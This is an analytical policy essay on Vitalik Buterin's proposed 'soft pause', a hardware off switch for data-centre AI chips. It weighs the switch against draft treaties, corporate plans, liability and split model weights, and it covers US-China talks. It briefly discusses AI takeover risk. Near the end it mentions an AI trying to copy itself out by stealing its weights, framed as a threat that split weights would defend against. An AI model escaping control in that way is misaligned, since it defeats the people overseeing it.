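Scher and colleagues would go further than Plan A. Their draft treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, used about four times the upper limit. People could keep using existing models. The draft can leave clusters of 16 H100s without inspectors because they would take about two years to reach 10²⁴ operations, assuming each chip runs at half its maximum speed of about 2 × 10¹⁵ simple operations a second.

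Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into better algorithms, because otherwise AI would keep improving below the compute limit. Governments would have to tell scientists what they may not study, as they do with nuclear and chemical weapons. Scher and colleagues accept that America would give up its lead, that inspections could leak secrets, that companies would lose money, and that the political will does not yet exist.

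| Route | What governments must do first | What it restricts | What happens if a country leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buterin's soft pause | Require the part in new data-centre chips | Most data-centre AI, for one to two years | It needs months to make unrestricted chips |
| Plan A | Find nearly all chips and let rivals inspect them | AI above a limit that rises over time | Its rival disables chips added since the deal |
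| Scher and colleagues' draft | Find the chips, admit inspectors and restrict research | Large training runs, possibly for decades | It may face sanctions |
| Aschenbrenner's plan | Win a long American lead | China's chips, once America has won | America relies on its superior power |

Buterin's scheme would require less of governments than the other proposals do in ordinary times, but more during a pause, because existing services would stop too. It would also need some of the same inspections as they do, because otherwise nobody would know whether an army had bought chips without the required part. It might therefore work better as an emergency measure within a wider agreement than as a substitute for one.

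### What the governments have agreed so far

At their September 2026 summit in Washington, Trump and Xi agreed to continue talks on AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The experts interviewed in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* did not expect the two sides to discuss comprehensive AI governance. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist, said both governments would first need to make their companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to share. Such a channel could give the signatories in Buterin's scheme their warning signs, but it would not slow AI development.

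The Chinese government supports more international control of AI than the American government. After the summit, its foreign ministry said that the United Nations should have the central role in AI governance (Yeni Şafak, *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*). In Shenzhen in November, Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks together and keep AI under human control (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). These positions fit the idea of international signatories fairly well, but Xi has not offered to let foreigners inspect or stop Chinese chips.

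Trump said on 20 November that America and China could work together on safeguards, and that "whoever wins SI wins". SI stands for super intelligence, his preferred term for AI. According to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), he added that he would not let American companies build data centres overseas. That would rule out Plan A's data centres in Mongolia.

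Chips remain a source of conflict between the United States and China. On 16 November the Commerce Department announced a rule to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres in other countries. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that the rule requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies based in the United States. China threatened countermeasures. The rule took effect on the day Trump and Xi met. Buterin complained in 2025 that export controls rest on the idea that "we trust our side, but not the other side", and American policy has since moved further in that direction.

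American companies have accepted only voluntary limits. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is not legally enforceable and provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. The Associated Press reported that Trump described it as the firms agreeing to "self-police". Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, which own a large part of the world's AI chips, did not sign.

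Public pressure in the United States, including November's 41 local ballot measures, has mostly been about data centres. Towns can refuse new data centres but cannot make Nvidia add a part to its chips. Voters who want cheaper electricity may also see little point in a switch that lets construction continue.

A soft pause would require Trump or a successor to stop treating AI as a race that one country wins, and to let international bodies stop American chips from running. China would have to admit inspectors to its chip factories, and both countries would have to include their militaries in the pause. Neither country's current official position comes close to this, although *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* in The Straits Times reports that the two leaders had planned to meet again in Miami in December.

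Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. To apply this to Buterin's scheme, the United States could fit the part to American chips but leave it inactive until Chinese chips had it too. Neither country would then risk having its chips stop while its rival's kept running. But if either government could refuse to activate the part, they might still be arguing when the crisis came. Buterin's answer to the charge of naivety was that they would have settled the matter by then.

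## Whether a global off switch fits decentralist principles

Buterin wants d/acc to protect people "without assuming that 'the good guys (or good AIs) are in charge'". His models are Switzerland, which is democratic, and Zomia, the South-East Asian highlands whose peoples long lived largely outside any state. He contrasts them with medieval lords, who defended people from castles and ruled them in return. The soft pause seems closer to the lords' arrangement, because three international bodies could switch off most of the world's AI hardware to protect everyone.

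Buterin treats centralised control as a matter of degree. His extreme example is a hypothetical world in which everybody wears a "freedom tag" that constantly uploads sound and video for machines to check. A much milder example, which he still considers harmful, is the secrecy of food and vaccine companies. The soft pause falls somewhere in between. It looks mild judged by what the signatories could do with their power, but alarming judged by how few of them there are.

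### A power to stop everyone or nobody

In the part of his essay about public funding, Buterin recommends credible neutrality and decentralisation as protections against planners who abuse their position. A credibly neutral rule plainly favours nobody, while decentralisation spreads decisions among many people. The soft pause is highly neutral but not very decentralised, so its defenders must show that neutrality is enough protection.

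Stock markets offer some evidence that people resent a halt much less when it applies to everyone. American exchanges halt all trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% in a day. They did so four times in March 2020, and few people accused them of taking sides. In January 2021 the broker Robinhood stopped its customers from buying GameStop shares while hedge funds could still trade them, which caused an outcry and a congressional hearing.

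Buterin's own test is to consider what happens if the people in charge are not good. Even if all three signatories are corrupt, they can't learn what any chip is computing, because the chips send them nothing. If all the chips have the same keys, the signatories can't stop an opposition newspaper's chips and leave the government's running, as the issuer of per-device licences could. If they sign every week regardless of danger, the world is no worse off than without a switch. The worst they can do is stop data-centre AI everywhere for no good reason. That would be very expensive, but it would also hurt their own countries, and everyone would notice.

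The scheme also does not restrict people's own computers. As older data-centre chips wore out, gamers and small businesses would own more of the computing power still available during a pause, and cloud companies would own less. A small country could lose the AI services it rents from abroad, but inspectors would not need to visit its citizens' homes.

The last argument in the switch's defence is that a world without one may be more centralised. Buterin thinks that where defence is hard, the likely result is a war of all against all and then rule by the strongest. Dario Amodei has a similar worry. He told CBS in September that one government could abuse AI as easily as one company could, and that he would prefer some joint oversight by democratically elected governments, according to Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*. His group would leave out China, whereas Buterin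 wants limits that apply to everyone equally. If the alternative is a single company or government with unmatched AI, three bodies that can only say "stop" concentrate power much less.

### Naam's case against a guardian

Ramez Naam, a computer scientist and science fiction writer, doubts that the race must end with a single winner. He was born in Egypt under a dictatorship and grew up hearing his family's stories about it. In *Plural AI*, an interview with the website Superalignment, Naam (2026) calls concentration of power the greatest risk from AI and wants as many people as possible to have AI. He thinks AI is more like the printing press than nuclear weapons. To show how rulers react to such technologies, he read aloud a 1501 decree in which Pope Alexander VI demanded full control of the presses because they could spread evil as well as good.

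Naam argues that AI has no natural monopoly. People find it hard to leave an operating system because their programs depend on it, but they can switch between language models with almost no difficulty. He thinks competition among several closed companies is much safer than a single laboratory, and that open models make a monopoly even less likely. He would also like companies to use their AIs to check one another's.

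If Naam is right, there is no winner for the off switch to guard against, and the defence loses its final step. But his argument about switching costs concerns customers, so it has little bearing on the case that worries Buterin, in which one laboratory's AI takes over its research and the laboratory's lead grows every month. Its customers could still leave, but rivals might have nothing comparable to offer them.

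Naam says he would change his mind if he believed that an AI model by itself could pose "a material extinction risk". Some well-informed people already believe this. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly even if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. Buterin would start a pause only when AI began to show that kind of danger, which is close to the condition under which Naam would change his mind.

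Buterin and Naam would still disagree about building the switch beforehand. Naam warns that the remedies people propose for AI "are themselves a risk factor for totalitarianism or concentration of power". Buterin cannot wait for the evidence that would persuade Naam, since chips with the trusted part would take years to spread. That is a good reason to prepare early, but governments could justify preparing almost any emergency power in the same way, so the strength of the argument depends on how likely this particular emergency is.

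### Objections from accelerationists and crypto

Effective accelerationists, or e/acc, want technology to advance as fast as possible and reject any pause. Andreessen's manifesto described deaths that faster AI development would have prevented as a form of murder. Guillaume Verdon, who founded the movement under the pseudonym Beff Jezos, has long argued that safety rules would help governments and a few companies monopolise AI. He and Buterin debated concentrated power, and whether anyone can or should steer AI, on a podcast from the investment firm a16z (listed in Society Speaks' *Who Controls AI Acceleration?*, 2026).

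Aaron Day, a libertarian activist, makes a cruder version of the argument in *I Actually Do Think It Was A Coup* (2026). He claims that closed laboratories want rent and Washington "wants the off switch", and that they would get neither from a model that people own. His wider claim that Jensen Huang's 11-day absence from Nvidia was a coup against open AI is speculation. His complaint fits Representative Foster's proposed chip licences better than Buterin's scheme, which no single government would control. Day runs much of his AI work on a Mac Studio, a desktop computer that Buterin would exempt.

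Objections from the cryptocurrency world are more awkward for Buterin because they come from his own tradition. *America Should Out-Open China*, from Coin Center, an advocacy group for cryptocurrency users, points out that the internet's core protocols stayed open even though it needed vast spending on cables and data centres. One could defend the soft pause in the same way, since it would control the expensive hardware and leave the software open, though whoever controls the infrastructure can often control what people do with open software.

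Most of the computers that add new transactions to Ethereum have relied on a few intermediaries, which made it possible to delay transactions without changing Ethereum's rules. In August 2022 the American government imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash, a program on Ethereum that hides where money came from. Within months, over 70% of new blocks (batches of transactions) came through intermediaries that left out Tornado Cash transactions. Those transactions still went through after a delay, because a single willing participant was enough to include them.

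A single unwilling signatory could stop all of Buterin's proposed chips. Designers of decentralised networks usually try to remove such points of failure. The justification for keeping one here is that, when an AI may be about to cause a catastrophe, stopping the chips by mistake is safer than letting them run by mistake. That holds during an emergency, but the chips would also need permission every week when there is no emergency.

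### Whether temporary powers stay temporary

The pause would last a year or two, but the signatories would keep their power for as long as manufacturers built the part into chips. Temporary controls can last longer than planned, as happened with the printing press, which Naam uses as an example. In 1662 England's Parliament passed an act that limited the number of printers and required a licence for books. It was meant to last two years, but Parliament kept renewing it. The act lapsed in 1679, was revived in 1685 and expired for good in 1695, 33 years after it was passed.

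A hardware switch has one advantage for decentralists over the law of 1662, because a government that wanted to keep the switch would have to keep requiring it in every new generation of chips. If chipmakers stopped adding the part and the world's compute kept growing 2.5-fold a year, only 10% of compute would still depend on the signatures after about two and a half years. Buterin could strengthen this safeguard by asking for a treaty that expires after, say, ten years, so that governments would have to agree again.

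Anthropic has reportedly preferred a much weaker brake. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin describes a draft federal bill that he says the company had been quietly circulating. To obtain an order under the bill, the commerce secretary would have to persuade a single federal court that a model posed an imminent risk and that nothing less restrictive would work. The order would expire after 45 days, and the government would have to prove its whole case again to renew it.

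A two-year halt would require 17 such orders in a row. If the government had a 90% chance of winning each one, independently of the others, it would have about a one in six chance of winning them all. This requirement protects companies well against a power that lasts longer than it is needed, but it would make a pause as long as Buterin's very unlikely. Under his scheme, AI stops unless all three signatories approve it, while under the bill it continues unless a judge keeps ordering it to stop. Few decentralists would want Buterin's rule in ordinary times, though few people who expect an AI takeover would want to rely on the bill in an emergency.

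### From a thousand chips to one

The compute threshold for a pause may also fall, even if nobody abuses it. Suppose governments decide that a cluster of 1,000 H100-equivalents is dangerous, and better algorithms cut the compute needed for the same result threefold each year. After two years, a cluster of 111 would be just as dangerous. After four years it would take 12, and after six years fewer than two, which a good home computer might provide.

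Regulators would then have to extend the rule to people's homes or accept that it no longer protected anyone. Buterin has chosen the second option, but officials at the time might choose the first for sincere safety reasons. No obvious design removes this pressure, but governments can at least write the consumer exemption into the treaty so that officials can't drop it on their own.

A limit fixed in H100-equivalents would catch more ordinary owners each year as chips improved. Other fixed thresholds have had similar effects. In 1999, American export rules treated Apple's Power Mac G4 as a supercomputer and restricted its sale to dozens of countries, though the government soon raised the limit. American banks have to report cash transactions above $10,000, a figure that dates from the early 1970s, when the money was worth about eight times as much. Congress left it unchanged for more than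 half a century, so a rule aimed at very large sums came to cover people buying second-hand cars.

A chip registry is a related worry because it records owners, which the weekly check doesn't. At present it would mostly list the data centres of a few giant companies, which would not amount to mass surveillance. But if the registry used Scher and colleagues' threshold of 16 H100-equivalents, a hostile government could use it to find and close university laboratories and small start-ups it disliked. A higher threshold would greatly reduce this danger.

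### Consumer devices and hospitals

There is some precedent for Buterin's hope that annoyance would keep the weekly check off consumer machines. In June 2013 Microsoft announced that its Xbox One console would have to connect to the internet at least once every 24 hours. Players objected, and Microsoft dropped the requirement within two weeks. But they were also angry about limits on second-hand games, and they knew about the check because Microsoft had announced it. The case suggests that consumers can defeat a check they notice and dislike, and that publicity protects them better than inconvenience does.

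Hospitals are a harder test of the claim that nobody could obtain an exception, because health ministers would have a sympathetic case for medical chips without the trusted part. But a chip that can read scans can also train an AI model, so the exemption would extend to anyone who managed to buy medical chips. If the exempt chips made up 3% of the world's compute, they alone would exceed the 1% that a 99% cut is supposed to leave running.

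A speed limit that applies to every chip would help hospitals without any exemptions. However, it would affect owners unequally, because an owner who can afford 20 times as many chips as it needs would barely notice a limit of 5% of full speed. The table shows what three owners could do under such a limit if each used all its chips for a single training run of 10²⁴ operations, the size above which Scher and colleagues would ban training. It uses their assumption that an H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second in practice.

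| Owner | H100-equivalents owned | Equivalent at 5% speed | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google (end of 2025) | 5,000,000 | 250,000 | About 67 minutes |
| A national research centre | 10,000 | 500 | About 23 days |
| A university laboratory | 200 | 10 | About 3.2 years |

The rule is the same for all three, but in practice it would stop only the university. Armies, like Google, could buy their way around it, which Buterin designed the scheme to prevent. A complete stop would treat owners more fairly, but it would also switch off the hospital's scans. Pressure for medical exceptions would therefore probably leave the device-independent design intact, but it would push the signatories towards a version that favours the rich.

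### Whether liability spreads power

Buterin calls liability "naturally d/acc-friendly", and in one respect it is far more decentralised than the pause. Thousands of judges and juries decide separate cases, so a bad decision hurts the parties to one lawsuit instead of stopping AI worldwide.

Ordinary lawsuits, however, are much harder for small companies to bear than for large ones. If a case cost $2 million to defend, a start-up with annual revenue of $4 million would lose half of it even if it won, while Alphabet would lose less than three minutes' revenue. There is similar evidence from privacy law. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg found that just after the EU's data protection rules took effect in 2018, websites used 15% fewer outside technology companies and the market for those services became 17% more concentrated. Those rules were backed by fines rather than lawsuits, but they gave websites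 a similar reason to keep the suppliers that looked safest.

Liability for catastrophes favors small companies, because they cannot pay for most of the harm and so bear much less of the risk than a large company doing the same thing. Compulsory insurance would correct this, but it could create a gatekeeper. If the law required cover and only the jointly owned insurer Trout proposes offered it, a growing company might need its rivals' approval to compete with them. The insurer could accept one company and refuse another, which the signatories in Buterin's proposal could not do. Limiting the requirement to a few large developers, as Trout recommends, would protect hobbyists and most start-ups. Legislators should also let regulators hear appeals from companies that the insurer refuses.

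### One trusted group

In autumn 2026, during a dispute with Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, Buterin discussed who should control AI. Alexander's essay *Against SURA* criticised people who want safety-minded AI companies to "stop unilaterally, raise awareness". On that view, the companies should stop building, their worried employees should quit, and countries should restrict AI without waiting for their rivals.

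Alexander would prefer a worldwide pause, which he calls Plan A, but thinks it probably won't happen, so he wants to keep a fallback, Plan C. Under Plan C, safety-minded companies would race ahead of the others, pause among themselves just before AI became really dangerous, and use their lead to make one system safe. They would release it at the last moment before the careless companies caught up. If the safety-minded companies stopped now or lost their most careful employees, nobody would be left to carry out the plan.

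He put the chance that an especially good version of this plan would work at 90% or more. He reached this rough figure by assuming that such a plan would cut his overall 25% estimate of doom by a little over half. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, found it extremely wild to expect a lead of six to 12 months to solve the problem.

Buterin objected by appealing to Alexander's own earlier essays. One recommends weapons that work better for good people than for bad ones, such as honest argument, over weapons that work equally well for both, such as violence. Buterin also took from the essays the rule that people should act in ways that would improve the world if everyone did the same. He argued that Plan C fails both tests, because anyone who believes himself to be the good guy can follow it. He thinks that in practice it amounts to the cruder view that America should race ahead and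 dominate.

EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) summarises Buterin's other objections. Plan C works only if developers can align a powerful system, separate its abilities from its safety, and keep control of it while working quickly. If several laboratories followed the plan, each might see the others' speed or weaker safeguards as a threat, and the pressure to stay ahead would reward secrecy. He added that the leading laboratories' plans to share the wealth focus on their own countries and include no enforceable promise to the rest of the world.

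Like Plan C, the soft pause lets AI development continue until it is nearly catastrophic, then relies on a small group to recognise when that point has come. Unlike Plan C, it would stop that group's own countries along with everyone else, so no country would gain by getting there first. It passes Buterin's test of what would happen if everyone adopted it, provided that nobody has a hidden stock of unrestricted chips. But if the three signatories answered only to a few powerful governments, they would be a small coalition of the kind he criticises.

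Alexander could fairly reply that he already supports a worldwide pause and was asking what to do if nobody agrees to one. Buterin's switch would not help in that case, because it also needs a worldwide agreement.

### Brakes that need no global body

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, thinks Alexander attacked a weak version of a unilateral pause. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) proposes that one leading laboratory stop its capability research and move the staff to safety work and products. The laboratory would define the pause to suit its own teams and resume if the others did not follow. This needs no signatories or special chips, but the company must judge whether its rivals are really responding, and Irving accepts that companies rarely act on such ambiguous evidence.

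Employees could also slow AI development. In Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize*, Alexander suggests that safety-minded staff at different companies organise and jointly refuse to do certain research. He notes that negotiations between unions face less antitrust scrutiny than deals between companies, and that skilled AI researchers are too scarce to replace easily. Giving hundreds of researchers the power to slow AI is more decentralised than giving it to three bodies, but it would affect only companies whose staff were willing and legally free to organise, and could do little about a Chinese military laboratory.

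OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes that companies continue to compete but agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities, and that developers prove they have safeguards before passing each threshold. OpenAI would measure progress partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. Hospitals could keep using existing models, so the limits would do much less damage than a soft pause. But somebody would have to test each company's model and interpret the results, which OpenAI concedes requires judgement. That person could treat some companies more leniently than others, which could not happen with a chip that checks a date and three signatures.

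### Open weights and split weights

In his November essay, Buterin also expressed sympathy for laboratories in China and elsewhere that publish their models' weights. Critics call some of them "distillation attackers" because they train their models on the answers of stronger ones, but Buterin finds it hard to take the insult seriously. According to EconoTimes, his reason is that countries without open models could end up depending on a few foreign firms. He had already argued for using the law to spread technology. Cryptonewz's *Vitalik Calls for Decentralized Future to Prevent Societal Collapse* describes his proposed tax, which would rise with how proprietary a technology is and fall to zero if it is open source.

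In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, Alexander calls open weights the only way an AI can truly belong to its user, and thinks they could make the difference between "free yeomen" and "corporate serfs". He also points out that they make gatekeeping impossible and so help criminals.

Buterin's other idea, which he calls a "transparent sandbox", is to divide a model's weights physically between jurisdictions, so that no organisation holds the whole model. For example, the first third of a model's layers could be in the United States, the second in Germany and the last in Singapore. Each site would run its layers and send the result to the next. A round trip through Virginia, Frankfurt and Singapore covers about 32,000 km, which takes light in optical fibre around 160 milliseconds. The model could therefore write about six tokens (words or word fragments) a second in each conversation.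 That is fast enough for a chatbot, but an agent that needed to write 100,000 tokens would take about four and a half hours.

A thief, or an AI trying to copy itself out, would have to break into all three sites. Any of the three countries could also stop the model by withholding its part. Split weights would work like Buterin's three signatures, but for a single model and without a registry or new chips. The main weakness is that the company that trained the model probably had a complete copy at some point, and outsiders would have to trust it to delete that copy. Training the model jointly across the three sites would avoid this problem but require sending far more data between them.

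Split weights could replace the soft pause if the danger came from one known model whose developer had agreed to divide it, but they would not help against a rival that kept its weights in one place. Open weights make a pause less effective but also less oppressive, because people could keep using their own copies at home while the data centres were off. Buterin can consistently support split weights, open weights and a soft pause, but the pause will gain less time as open models become more powerful.

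He still supported slowing AI when he wrote the essay, since he had defended a slower build-out of data centres three weeks earlier. A few willing companies and countries could try split weights on the next large model without an agreement between the US and China.
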